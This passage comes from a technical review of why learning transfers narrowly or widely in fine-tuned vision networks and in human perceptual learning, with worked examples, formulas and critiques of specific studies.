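Keeping the features stable may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) treats it as one of three conditions for robust fine-tuning. The other two are that the weights stay close to their pre-trained values and that the error rises only slowly when the weights shift. One existing method, FARE, made features more stable against deliberately misleading changes to an image, but its weights drifted and it lost accuracy on unfamiliar images.

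### Invariance that stays with its class

Even if fine-tuning left the pre-trained features intact, they might not be invariant to viewpoint for the new objects. A network that saw cups and chairs from many sides during pre-training may have learned to handle changes of viewpoint for those objects but not in general.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this idea with handwritten Japanese characters. They made three versions of the dataset, one with randomly rotated characters, one with varied background brightness, and one with thickened or thinned strokes. Each change affects all characters in the same way, so a network could in principle learn to ignore it on one character and then ignore it on the rest. For each version, they built 30 training sets that differed in which characters were common. Each set had 4,828 images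 of the most common character and five of the rarest. They describe no pre-training stage, so the experiment is about how invariance spreads between classes rather than fine-tuning itself.

They measured how much a network's answer changes when a picture $x$ becomes a transformed picture $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat P(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A value of zero means complete invariance. For all three changes, the value was higher for classes with fewer training images, so a network that was invariant to the rotation of common characters was still sensitive to the rotation of rare ones.

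Showing the rare characters more often later in training reduced the sensitivity but left the trend in place. Repetition shows the network the same few pictures again without adding new rotations. In another control, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more transformed copies of them. The trend remained, so the variety of transformations mattered more than the number of characters.

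Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the changes in background and stroke thickness, and used it to create more varied pictures of every character. Sensitivity became more even across classes, and accuracy averaged over classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for backgrounds and from 39.5% to 49.2% for strokes. Lack of variety is therefore a probable cause of the problem for these two changes. They did not try this method on rotation because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to imitate it.

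They do not explain why invariance stays with its class. The networks may have learned what each common character looks like at many angles, and this example-based invariance would be useless for a rare character. The training sets may also have contributed, because the most common character supplied 61% of the pictures and therefore most of the experience with rotation. Siddiqui and colleagues' results with paperclips suggest that networks can transfer some of what they learn about rotation from one object to another. Seeing many objects from a few sides each may teach this better than seeing one object from every side.

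A fine-tuned network resembles one trained on Zhou and colleagues' uneven sets, because its training covers a wide range of images from the pre-training categories but only a narrow range from the new ones. If its invariance is tied to classes, it could recognise a teapot from any side and still fail on a kettle if its training images showed the kettle only from the front. This could happen even if fine-tuning distorted no features, and training the readout first would not prevent it.

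### Less variable responses

Research on perceptual learning offers a different account of what training changes. In *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) looked at how responses to one stimulus vary from trial to trial. If each unit's activity is one coordinate, the response on one trial is a point, and the points from many trials with the same stimulus form a cloud, which they call a manifold. To tell two tilts apart, a readout has to separate their clouds.

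Cheng and colleagues measured how easily a linear readout could do this with a form of Fisher information:

$$I = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{n\,\Delta\theta^2\,\bar\lambda}\sum_i \frac{(\hat d\cdot\xi_i)^2}{\hat\lambda_i}.$$

Here $d$ is the line between the centres of the two clouds, $\hat d$ is its direction, $n$ is the number of units, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in tilt and $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance. $\xi_i$ is the direction of the clouds' $i$-th axis, and $\hat\lambda_i$ is the variance along that axis relative to the average. Training can therefore improve discrimination by moving the centres apart, shrinking the clouds, turning the line between the centres towards a direction in which the clouds are thin, or changing the clouds' shape. If the centres stay in place and the average variance halves, the information doubles.

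Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned networks like Wenliang and Seitz's to detect a tilt of 1 degree in gratings at ten levels of contrast and eight of noise, training ten networks at each of four reference tilts. The centres of the clouds did not move significantly further apart in any layer, and they moved slightly closer together in the lowest two. The variance fell in all five layers. The line between the centres turned by about 50 to 70 degrees, which by itself would have added information, but the change in the clouds' shape largely cancelled the benefit. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the shrinking of the clouds was the main cause of the improvement. They got the same result with a second pre-trained network, fine-tuned to judge the direction of moving dots.

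Brain recordings showed a broadly similar pattern. In 22 people who practised a motion task for ten days, the variance of brain-scan responses fell slightly in one motion-sensitive area and moderately in another, while the distance between the centres did not change significantly. In two monkeys trained to judge contrast, the variance of activity in a mid-level visual area fell sharply, and the change in distance narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.054$).

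Other evidence suggests that training moves clusters of neural responses apart as well as shrinking them. In a preprint, *Geometric reshaping of task-relevant representations in the primary visual cortex*, Corbo, Caglar and colleagues (2026) compared mice trained to distinguish tilts with untrained mice that saw the same patterns. In the trained mice, V1 responses formed tighter clusters from the start of each trial, and the clusters moved further apart as the trial went on.

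Another reason the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning is that Cheng and colleagues added random noise to every image, so their networks had to learn to suppress it. A network with fixed weights responds identically each time it receives the same clean photograph of a kettle, so there is no variation in its responses to reduce unless the photographs vary.

The study also tested only the trained stimuli. Cheng and colleagues say it remains unclear how the improvement generalises to other stimuli, so they have explained the learning but not its specificity. If training suppresses noise that affects all tilts alike, the clouds for untrained tilts should shrink too and the skill should transfer. If it suppresses noise only in the units that respond to the trained tilt, the skill should be specific to that tilt. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* relates generalisation to the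 number of dimensions the readout uses.

### Predictions for tilts, views and exemplars

The three accounts imply different predictions for the kettles. The original accounts don't include predictions for each kind of change, so the table extends their reasoning.

| Account | Tilted kettle | Kettle seen from the side | Another kettle of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Transfer falls as overlap with the upright pictures falls | Transfer falls as the view shares less with the front view | Little loss if the two kettles look alike |
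| Class-bound invariance | Failure, even if the network can recognise tilted teapots | Failure, even if the network can recognise teapots from the side | No clear prediction, because individuals vary in ways particular to their category |
| Manifold shrinkage | Transfer if responses to tilted kettles also become less variable | Transfer if responses to side views also become less variable | Transfer if responses to the new kettle also become less variable |

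For orientation, Wenliang and Seitz's results with gratings are consistent with feature distortion. Their readout started at zero, the condition under which the theory predicts distortion, and the information gained in the top layers was concentrated around the trained tilt. But testing the theory would require comparing readout-only, full and two-stage training on the same rotated gratings. Zhou and colleagues tested rotation directly, without a pre-training stage, and found that invariance was tied to particular classes. It is unknown whether broad pre-training would have carried the invariance over to the rare characters.

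The evidence on viewpoint is less direct, because neither Kumar and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested a change of viewpoint. Madan and colleagues did, with networks trained from scratch. These networks could often recognise a car from a direction in which they had seen only other cars, so their invariance to viewpoint can't have been entirely specific to each class.

For exemplars, the test with new animal subtypes supports feature distortion, since full fine-tuning did worse than both alternatives. But brown bears differ from black bears more than two kettles of the same model differ from each other, so the loss could be smaller when only the exemplar changes. The closest evidence on shrinkage comes from Jang and Tong's work with noisy pictures, where the lower layers became more stable for both trained and untrained objects, while the highest layers became more stable mainly for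 trained ones.

To tell distortion from class-bound invariance, the kettle shop could fine-tune three copies of one network on the front views: one by training only the readout, one in two stages, and one in full. It could then test them on side views that still show the spout. If the first two copies did better than the third, distortion would be the likely cause. If all three failed, the shop could add pictures of toasters and teapots from every side to the training set and train again. If the copies still failed on the kettles, that would suggest class-bound invariance, provided that a readout trained on side views of the kettles could tell the two kettle models apart.

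## Training that widens transfer

Adding pictures of teapots from every side can broaden a narrow training set, but it helps only if the network learns something from them that it can use on the kettles. Striped patches are well suited to studying this because a researcher can vary one property of the stripes and keep everything else the same.

### Varying the width of the stripes

In *Variability in training unlocks generalization in visual perceptual learning through invariant representations*, Manenti, Dizaji and Schwiedrzik (2023) trained 28 people to judge whether a grating was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference. Two groups practised on fine differences of 0.5 to 2.75 degrees, and two on coarser ones of 3 to 5.25 degrees. In each pair, one group saw gratings of a single spatial frequency, 1.70 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the other saw three frequencies (0.53,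 1.70 and 2.76) in mixed order. The frequency did not affect the correct answer.

All four groups improved by similar amounts, so the variation did not detectably reduce improvement on the trained task, though a modest reduction could go undetected in groups this small. Everyone then judged gratings with a new frequency, 0.96, first at the trained location and later 8 degrees away. The table gives a specificity index for each test, where zero means full transfer and a negative value means people did even better than before.

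| Training | New frequency | New frequency at a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Fine differences, one frequency | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Fine differences, three frequencies | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Coarse differences, one frequency | −0.06 | 0.50 |
| Coarse differences, three frequencies | −0.35 | −0.31 |

Coarse training at one frequency transferred to a new frequency but not to a new location. Only the groups with varied training transferred to both, even though they had always trained at the same location.

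The test frequency lay between two of the three trained frequencies, so people might have interpolated. Manenti and colleagues therefore trained another group at 1.70, 2.54 and 2.76, all above the test frequency, and again found better transfer than after training with one frequency.

The participants didn't take the new tests before training, so the index relies on pilot tests with other people, who found the new frequency and location about as hard as the trained ones. The experiment also kept the same reference tilt throughout, so it doesn't show whether varied stripes help a skill transfer to another orientation.

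### Invariance as the explanation

The skill could rely on cells that respond to a tilt only when the stripes have a certain width, or on cells that respond to it at any width. When the width varies between trials, the second kind are useful on every trial rather than only some, so they get more training. These cells are more common in higher visual areas, whose broad coverage of the visual field would explain why varying the stripes helped people at a new location.

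Manenti and colleagues looked for such a shift in the network designed by Wenliang and Seitz. They fine-tuned it from its pre-trained weights 25 times for each of the four kinds of training. Varied training lowered the specificity index at the new frequency by 0.39 for fine differences and by 0.64 for coarse ones. Varied training also used 60 pictures at each step instead of 20, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity as well as the human experiment does.

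To measure invariance, the researchers showed each network gratings at 20 tilts and three stripe frequencies and correlated a layer's responses to each pair of gratings. They divided the average correlation between gratings with the same tilt but different frequencies by the average correlation between all other pairs. A high ratio means the layer's responses depend on tilt but depend little on stripe frequency.

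The ratio rose with training, most in the top layer and after varied training. It also predicted transfer. Among networks trained on fine differences, its correlation with the specificity index was −0.30 in the first layer and −0.89 in the fifth. The number of units sensitive to frequency fell in every layer, whereas one would expect it to rise if the network had learned each frequency separately.

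These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they pool networks from constant and varied training. If variety raised invariance and transfer through separate mechanisms, they would still correlate. The researchers also chose to analyse the networks after 100 steps because the networks' pattern of transfer was then most like the human one. A direct test would make the top layer invariant by some means other than varied training and see whether transfer improves.

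### Shifting the stripes or changing their contrast

If varied training works through invariance, the result should depend on which property varies. Akkoyunlu and Schwiedrzik (2025), in *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning*, compared two properties that have no bearing on tilt. They varied the grating's phase (the position of the stripes within the patch) for one group and the contrast between its light and dark stripes for the other.

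The brain becomes invariant to contrast and phase at different stages. Some of the first V1 cells to respond to tilt already tolerate changes in contrast, but tolerance of phase begins in later V1 cells and is complete only in the next area, V2. Each of these later cells responds to a larger part of the visual field, so what is learned from practice with varied phase should transfer further across it.

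People practised 1,000 trials a day for four days and took tests at the trained location and at locations 5 and 11.5 degrees away. The analysis covers 29 people and excludes 11 others who had learned little or nothing. The group that practised with varied phase and the group that practised with varied contrast improved about equally at the trained location and the nearer new one. At the far location, the smallest tilt they could detect fell by 1.99 degrees in the varied-phase group and by 1.31 degrees in the varied-contrast group, a significant difference ($p = 0.0038$). In Akkoyunlu and Schwiedrzik's supplementary analysis, the difference didn't depend on whether people had trained in the upper or lower half of the visual field.

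The paper's title overstates this result. The contrast group improved by 1.40 degrees at the trained place and almost as much at the far place. Some of the gain at the far place may have come from taking the tests twice, since there was no untrained group for comparison. No group trained with both phase and contrast held constant, so the experiment shows that varying the phase helped more than varying the contrast, but not whether varying the contrast helped at all.

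A second result fits the explanation better. In the phase group, people who improved more at the near place also tended to improve more at the far one ($r = 0.71$), as expected if the same cells cover both places. In the contrast group, the two gains were unrelated ($r = 0.09$).

Varying the trained property doesn't guarantee transfer either. *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning* reports an experiment with 24 trained and 12 untrained locations in which learning stayed specific to location. An engineer therefore can't assume that any extra variety will help. Photographing the kettles under ten different lamps may teach a network to tolerate changes in lighting without helping it recognise a kettle whose spout points sideways.

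### Double training

People can also transfer a skill without practising a varied version of it. In double training, they practise the main task under one condition and an unrelated task under another. For example, someone might learn to judge small tilts of vertical stripes and, in separate blocks, judge the contrast of horizontal ones. Xiong and colleagues report that in their group's earlier experiments, this second task let the tilt skill transfer completely to the perpendicular stripes. Skill at judging whether two gratings were out of line also transferred to a new place, often completely, once people had done an unrelated task there.

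The second task shows people the new orientation and makes them attend to it. Xiong and colleagues separated exposure from attention by presenting flashing noise to one eye, which keeps people from noticing a patch shown to the other. One group reported the colour of a dot in the noise while a hidden patch at the perpendicular tilt stimulated the other eye. A second group guessed whether a hidden picture was a patch or a letter C, though no picture was shown. A third group made the same guesses with real hidden pictures.

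| Added to practice on tilt | Fall in threshold, trained tilt | Fall in threshold, perpendicular tilt | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1% | 11.8% | 0.25 |
| Hidden patch, attention elsewhere | 50.6% | 33.7% | 0.72 |
| Attention, no patch | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.77 |
| Hidden patch and attention | 45.1% | 39.0% | 0.86 (from group averages) |

Neither the hidden patch nor the guessing produced a significant improvement in people who hadn't practised judging tilt. The additions must therefore have allowed something learned in practice to transfer. But each group had only nine or ten people. The first two additions gave significantly more transfer than practice alone, but after correction for multiple comparisons, neither differed significantly from practice with the noise and dot task but no hidden patch ($p = 0.067$ and $p = 0.058$).

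Researchers disagree about what people learned from the practice. Xiong and colleagues argue that people learn a general rule at a high level of the brain. The rule fails at a new tilt because ordinary training neither stimulates the cells for that tilt nor directs attention to it, so the rule never becomes connected to those cells. On this view, specificity is a by-product of how psychologists train people and provides little evidence about where learning happens.

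Lange and colleagues acknowledge the challenge but point to many studies in which learning did become specific after long practice at the limit of what people can see. Five sessions may be too few for that. They also cite Harris, Gliksberg and Sagi, who attribute specificity to adaptation, the weakening of a response when the same stimulus is repeated. In their experiments, preventing adaptation abolished specificity to position. An unrelated task might reduce adaptation by interrupting the repetition, but that would not obviously explain why attending to an absent patch helped.

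An engineer could imitate double training by fine-tuning a network to tell the kettles apart in front views while a second readout learns another task from side views. The second task would have to make the network keep or develop features that the first one also needs. Naming the kettles' colour might not do this, because a network can learn colour without any feature for handles.

### Starting with easy examples

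The order of the training examples can also matter. Cohen and Weinshall trained a small network from scratch, and it learned a hard search task better after training on an easy version first. *The curriculum effect in visual learning* examines whether starting with an easy task also widens transfer, and compares people with a fine-tuned network.

People judged tilt around a reference of 145 degrees, with patches in two opposite corners of the screen. One group practised only on 1-degree differences. Another practised on easier 5-degree differences for the first half of training and 1-degree differences for the second, and a third saw both in random order. All three groups were tested on 1-degree differences, with the reference turned by 90 degrees and the patches moved to the other two corners. The two groups that had seen easy examples did significantly better than the group that had not,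 and did not differ significantly from each other.

The network was a version of Wenliang and Seitz's, with added connections from every layer directly to the readout. The main test doubled the spatial frequency of the stripes, and further runs rotated the reference by 15 degrees. Easy examples helped here too, but the network did better when they came first than when they were mixed in. *Easing into learning*, an earlier account by the same team (Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari, 2024), reports a better specificity index on half-degree differences after easy-to-hard training (0.31) than after training on the hard task alone (0.47).

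People who saw mixed examples varied a lot. Those who did much better on the early easy trials than on the early hard ones tended to transfer more ($r = 0.45$), as if they had learned in easy-to-hard order. The researchers tried counting different numbers of early trials and this was the highest correlation they found, so it probably overstates the link. In the network, they could control the mixture directly, and transfer was better when easy examples made up a larger share of the first 25 steps ($r = 0.91$).

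Their explanation concerns the number of different features on which the readout relies. Adding the direct connections had moved nearly all the learning into the readout, and freezing the other layers gave the same pattern of results. The researchers took the 150 units with the largest readout weights, recorded their responses to 100 natural photographs and calculated the effective rank of the responses. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th independent pattern in the responses, the usual definition is

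$$r_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Two equally strong patterns give a rank of 2. If one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%, the rank is 1.38, because the second contributes little.

Networks with a lower rank transferred better ($r = -0.69$ across the three kinds of training), while the rank of 150 randomly chosen units was not significantly related to transfer. Any unit that responds to tilt can detect a coarse difference, so a network that starts training on coarse differences can use just a few such units. Training on fine differences may lead it to use texture or local contrast as well, and these cues can disappear when the stripes change. Most of the network's influential units became influential in the first 200 of 1,000 steps, so an easy start still affects the readout after the task becomes hard.

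The researchers also trained a network only on the hard task but let it adjust the readout weights of just 150 units, the ones that a network with a mostly easy start had come to use. It transferred better than an unrestricted network, and even better than the network used to choose the units. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the chosen units respond more selectively to tilt as well as having a lower rank, so the benefit could come from picking relevant units rather than similar ones. The researchers acknowledge that having fewer weights to adjust may also help.

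The relation between rank and transfer also failed to appear in some of the other pre-trained networks they tested. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found that going from simple to complex examples slightly raised the dimension of a network's internal responses, from 2.27 to 2.37. The two findings are compatible because the second concerns the features themselves, not the part of them that the readout uses. In that study, starting with simple examples helped the network separate exceptions it had previously grouped together. A low dimension is therefore not a goal in its own right, and a network that has to tell two kettles apart from any side may need more features than one that is shown only their spouts.

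### Adding rotations and views

Engineers usually widen a training set through augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures. The network $f$ then learns to reduce the average error

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, $t$ a randomly chosen alteration and $\ell$ the error on one picture. The label stays the same whatever the alteration, so the engineer has to be sure that the alteration doesn't change the right answer. Turning a photograph of kettle A leaves it a photograph of kettle A. Turning only one of the two gratings in a tilt comparison can reverse the answer.

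Pictures rotated within the image plane are easy to make because a computer can produce them from a single photograph. The training angles have to cover those expected in use. Yovel and colleagues tilted their training pictures by up to 40 degrees, and their face networks still lost a great deal of accuracy on upside-down faces. The benefit of training on rotated pictures also seems limited to similar changes, since networks trained this way in Abbas and Deny's study did much better on rotated pictures than on objects turned in depth.

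Training on new viewpoints requires new photographs or images rendered from a computer model of the object. In the network with three weights, adding a single side view is enough. If the training set contains both the front view and the side view, $b_1$ and $b_2$ start equal and grow equally, and training ends with both answers correct. Real objects need more views, and accuracy on the original view can fall slightly, as it did in Luo and Müller's networks when the camera range widened. Zhou and colleagues found that a network can learn an invariance for one class without applying it to others, which is a reason to photograph both kettles from the side, not just one.

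### Averaging the old and new weights

Sometimes nobody can supply pictures of the changed kind. Weight averaging, or WiSE-FT, uses none. The engineer fine-tunes the network as usual and then mixes its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes all the pre-trained weights, $\theta_1$ the same weights after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. The result is one network the same size as the original, so it takes no longer to run. The pre-trained network needs a working readout, which CLIP can build from the class names.

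The three-weight network shows the compromise. Suppose it is good at side views but poor at front views after pre-training, with $b_1 = 0.5$, $b_2 = 1$ and $v = 1$. The correct answer is 1 for both views. Full fine-tuning again uses only the front view.

| Weights | Answer, front view | Answer, side view |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Averaged ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.73 | 1.10 |
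| Fine-tuned ($\alpha = 1$) | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Averaging halves the error that fine-tuning introduced on the side view and gives up about half of the gain on the front view. This can still make a classifier more accurate, because small errors don't matter as long as each picture stays on the right side of a boundary. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five other collections of the same kinds of object. Averaging raised accuracy on these by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and also raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points. Most of the five collections vary the style or source of the pictures. ObjectNet varies viewpoint and rotation, but it also varies the background.

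Averaging can restore an ability that fine-tuning has damaged, but it can't create one that the original model lacked. In the original version of the three-weight example, the readout started at zero, so the network's output for side views was zero before fine-tuning. Averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ would lower its fine-tuned side-view output from 0.786 to 0.393. If CLIP couldn't tell the two kettles apart from the side before fine-tuning, averaging is unlikely to help the shop either.

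### Restricting the update

Besides weight averaging and two-stage fine-tuning, an engineer can protect what the network already knows by limiting how far fine-tuning can change it. Low-rank adaptation leaves a layer's original weights $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two small matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ is 8 by 1,000 and $B$ is 1,000 by 8, so training adjusts only 16,000 weights. The change to the layer's output, $BAx$, always lies in a space of at most eight dimensions, and it is zero for any input $x$ at right angles to all eight rows of $A$.

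Training this way needs less memory, but it doesn't control which directions change. $A$ and $B$ are still fitted to the front views, and a change along a single direction can worsen performance on the side views if they depend on it. Li and colleagues found that such methods roughly matched full fine-tuning on unfamiliar styles, which is a good reason to use them when memory is short but isn't evidence that they widen transfer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' block-tower models, which also used low-rank adaptation, still failed on pyramids unless the training pictures included some.

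### Tuning a general model on many views

The methods so far try to fine-tune a pre-trained network without losing too much of what it has learned. Another approach is to improve the pre-trained network first. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP and similar models on more than four million captioned pictures showing over 100,000 objects, each from several sides.

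Ruan and colleagues train models to match pictures to captions and also to produce similar features for different views of the same object. They find the views whose features lie furthest from the object's typical ones and pull those closer. Views that already agree need no correction, and forcing them all together could erase useful detail. The training changes only small added components, which limits both the computation and the drift from the original model. They report better recognition from new viewpoints, while performance on ordinary pictures is largely kept.

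The gain is in handling different viewpoints, mostly when naming everyday categories. The repair shop's requirement is harder, because the network must move its representation of kettle A's side view towards that of A's front view without also moving it towards kettle B. If the training captions call both "a steel kettle", they don't distinguish A from B, and the network could get better at recognising kettles from any angle without learning to tell the two apart. The shop would still need labelled side views of both, though perhaps fewer than if it had started from the original CLIP.

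## How learning in networks differs from learning in people

People's learning is often specific to what they practised, and networks usually transfer some of what they learn, so the claim that networks learn specifically while people learn generally is too simple. People who practised judging vertical stripes often gained little on horizontal ones, and Jang and Tong's participants who trained on noisy images of animals showed no clear gain on noisy images of teapots. In the same experiments, networks transferred more than people did, unless the networks already had some experience with noise.

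Networks and people may differ in which changes of orientation, viewpoint or exemplar they cope with, how early in learning they start to generalise, and what rule they use to reach an answer. A network can match people on one of these and not on another.

### Tied to place but not to contrast

Barnes-Diana, Sasaki and Watanabe (2025), in *Similarities and differences between characteristics of feedforward convolutional neural network models*, trained networks on a classic perceptual learning task that involves judging small differences in contrast around a reference level. When people practise this task at one place or one reference contrast, they improve only at that place or contrast. They also fail to learn when the trials mix several reference contrasts at random, although the same amount of practice in separate blocks works.

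In all the networks, learning was partly specific to place. Unlike people's learning, it wasn't specific to contrast, and random mixing didn't prevent it.

Learning can be specific to position even in a network that applies the same filters at every position. This specificity probably comes from the later layers, which can give the same feature a different weight at each position. Barnes-Diana and colleagues note that earlier networks, including the small one that Cohen and Weinshall trained from scratch, had shown it too.

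As for the order of trials, Barnes-Diana and colleagues suggest that people group neighbouring trials into meaningful categories, and that the networks had no mechanism for this. Random order doesn't always prevent human learning. Manenti and colleagues' participants improved normally when three stripe frequencies were mixed, but frequency was irrelevant to their task, whereas here people judge contrast itself.

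The source is a conference abstract that reports no accuracies and doesn't specify whether the networks had any pre-training, and no full paper appears to have followed. A clear strength of the design is that Barnes-Diana and colleagues looked for training settings that gave the networks a human-like learning curve, so a difference in the pace of learning can't easily explain the other differences between networks and people.

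### Learning from the same 36 pictures

Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, gave people and fine-tuned networks the same few pictures and tracked their learning from the start. They made new objects with software that imitates the growth of embryos and the branching of species. The software turned a twenty-sided solid into three parent shapes and generated 100 descendants from each. Each set of descendants formed a category with an invented name (Lauz, Puns or Eulf). The members of a category resemble one another in overlapping ways, so no single feature defines it. People struggled with the categories in a pretest, so the researchers kept only the half of each category whose members looked most alike.

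The training set had six objects from each of three categories, each seen from two directions 90 degrees apart, for a total of 36 pictures. Everyone went through the set six times, or six epochs, and was tested after each one on 51 new pictures. For each category, eight of these pictures showed a training object from a new direction, and nine showed a new object.

Twelve people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and chose one of the three names. In training they were told whether they were right and saw the correct name after an error. They got no feedback in the tests.

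The six networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet, were three older designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three newer ones (a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet). Huber and colleagues gave each a new readout for three classes and fine-tuned it 20 times on the 36 pictures.

| Learner | Training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (the seven analysed) | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Older networks | 92.3% | 74.6% |
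| Newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% |

The human scores come from the last epoch, while the networks' scores come from their best epochs because some networks got worse on new pictures towards the end of training.

To compare the two curves, Huber and colleagues define generalisation lag as the average gap between them:

$$\Delta G = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\left(a^{\text{train}}_i - a^{\text{test}}_i\right).$$

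Here $a^{\text{train}}_i$ and $a^{\text{test}}_i$ are the accuracies on training and test pictures in epoch $i$. The set $E$ includes only epochs in which training accuracy is significantly above chance and test accuracy has not begun to fall.

| Learner | Design | Epochs included | Generalisation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 2 to 6 | 0.002 |
| AlexNet | Older | 3 to 5 | 0.122 |
| VGG-16 | Older | 3 to 5 | 0.107 |
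| ResNet-50 | Older | 1 to 4 | 0.232 |
| Vision transformer | Newer | 2 to 4 | 0.178 |
| ConvNeXt | Newer | 2 to 5 | 0.048 |
| EfficientNet | Newer | 2 to 6 | 0.256 |

Neither the size of a network nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its lag.

New views of training objects were about as hard as pictures of new objects, with no consistent difference for people or any network. Eight of the nine pictures of each new object also showed it from an untrained direction, so they changed both the exemplar and the viewpoint. Changing the exemplar as well as the viewpoint therefore seems to have added little difficulty, perhaps because the researchers had kept the objects that looked most alike.

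### What the lag measures

People and networks were all above chance on new pictures by the second epoch, and people's final score on these pictures was close to the older networks' best. These scores don't show that networks start to generalise later than people do, although the word "lag" suggests it. The lag comes mostly from the networks' much higher scores on the training pictures. A network that generalised as fast as a person but also memorised its training pictures would have a large lag.

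Huber and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing two phases of learning in the networks, which first learn features specific to the training pictures and later refine them into general ones. In their account, people form general representations from the start. If this fully explained the result, the networks' scores on new pictures should eventually catch up with their scores on training pictures. At their best epochs, however, the older networks were still about 18 points better on training pictures than on new ones, and the newer networks were 13 points better. Over six epochs, this looks more like a lasting gap than a delay.

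The finding that people and networks used their data equally well also says less than it seems to. Huber and colleagues measure data efficiency as the rise in test accuracy from one epoch to the next, divided by the number of training pictures. When these values are averaged over all six epochs, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{a^{\text{test}}_i-a^{\text{test}}_{i-1}}{36} = \frac{a^{\text{test}}_6-a^{\text{test}}_0}{216}.$$

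With $a^{\text{test}}_0$ set at chance, people gained about 0.19 percentage points per picture. Similar average efficiency therefore means the same thing as similar final accuracy.

If people and networks all started at chance, their scores imply a transferred gain of roughly 0.92 for people, 0.70 for the older networks and 0.79 for the newer ones. All three groups show partial specificity, and people show the least. These figures are probably too low, because the comparison is with the training pictures themselves.

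Timing may hide some of this memory in people. Training answers come from throughout an epoch, while the learner is still improving, and the test comes at the end. A learner who remembered no particular picture should therefore do slightly better on an equally hard test. People scored 3.6 points higher on the training pictures in the last epoch but only 0.2 points higher on average over all five, so in the other four they must have done slightly better on the tests on average. The human lag may be near zero partly because the small effects of memory and improvement during the epoch offset each other. The same timing applies to the networks, so it can't explain why their lags are larger.

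The human average also comes from only seven people. Even if all their answers were independent, their average lag would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and differences between people would add to that. EfficientNet's lag of 25.6 points differs from theirs by far more than this error, but it is much less certain that ConvNeXt's lag of 4.8 points really differs from theirs.

Huber and colleagues excluded one person who began above chance and four who did not meet their criterion for learning, which was to start training significantly below one's own average and finish significantly above it. This criterion could also exclude someone who learned within the first few pictures and then stayed level. Excluding people who learned nothing can't have produced the tiny human lag, because someone who guesses throughout has no lag either. But it does make people look more accurate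 and data-efficient in comparison with the networks, whose averages include all 20 runs, which varied widely. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term anthropofabulation for the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability, and averaging only successful learners can contribute to that picture.

All six networks trained at the same constant learning rate, 0.001, without augmentation. A rate that suits one design can make another fit 36 pictures too quickly. Huber and colleagues recommend trying other settings, and readout-only or two-stage fine-tuning would be obvious candidates. So far, the lags have been shown for only one way of fine-tuning these networks.

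### The first few examples

Huber and colleagues first tested learning after 36 pictures, so their results don't show what a learner can do after one or two. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, measured learning picture by picture. Seventy people learned online to tell apart pairs of new computer-generated objects. For each of 64 pairs, they saw 100 greyscale pictures for about 200 milliseconds each. After each picture, they pressed one of two keys and found out whether they were right. Every picture was new and showed the object at a random size, position and angle against a random background.

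People could only guess on the first picture. After feedback on that one, they were right 65% of the time on the second. They reached 75% after about four examples and 87% by the hundredth picture.

Lee and DiCarlo compared them with 2,408 models. Each took the features from one layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, kept them frozen and trained only a readout. After each picture, the readout's weights $w$ changed by a simple rule:

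$$w \leftarrow w + \beta x.$$

Here $x$ represents the picture's features, and $\beta$ is a number that depends on the feedback. Seven versions of the rule each calculated $\beta$ differently. The choice of features accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched human learning curves, and the choice of rule for less than 0.1%.

Every model was significantly worse than people over the first five pictures, but many equalled or beat them over the last few. This is compatible with the similar data efficiency that Huber and colleagues found, because they began testing after the point where people's advantage was clearest.

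In a second experiment, people practised for ten trials on one picture of each of two objects, then judged versions of those pictures altered in nine ways, each at four strengths. They were nearly perfect when the object changed position, turned within the image plane, or appeared at a different contrast or on a new background. They did worse when it turned in depth, changed size or became blurred, depending on how large the change was.

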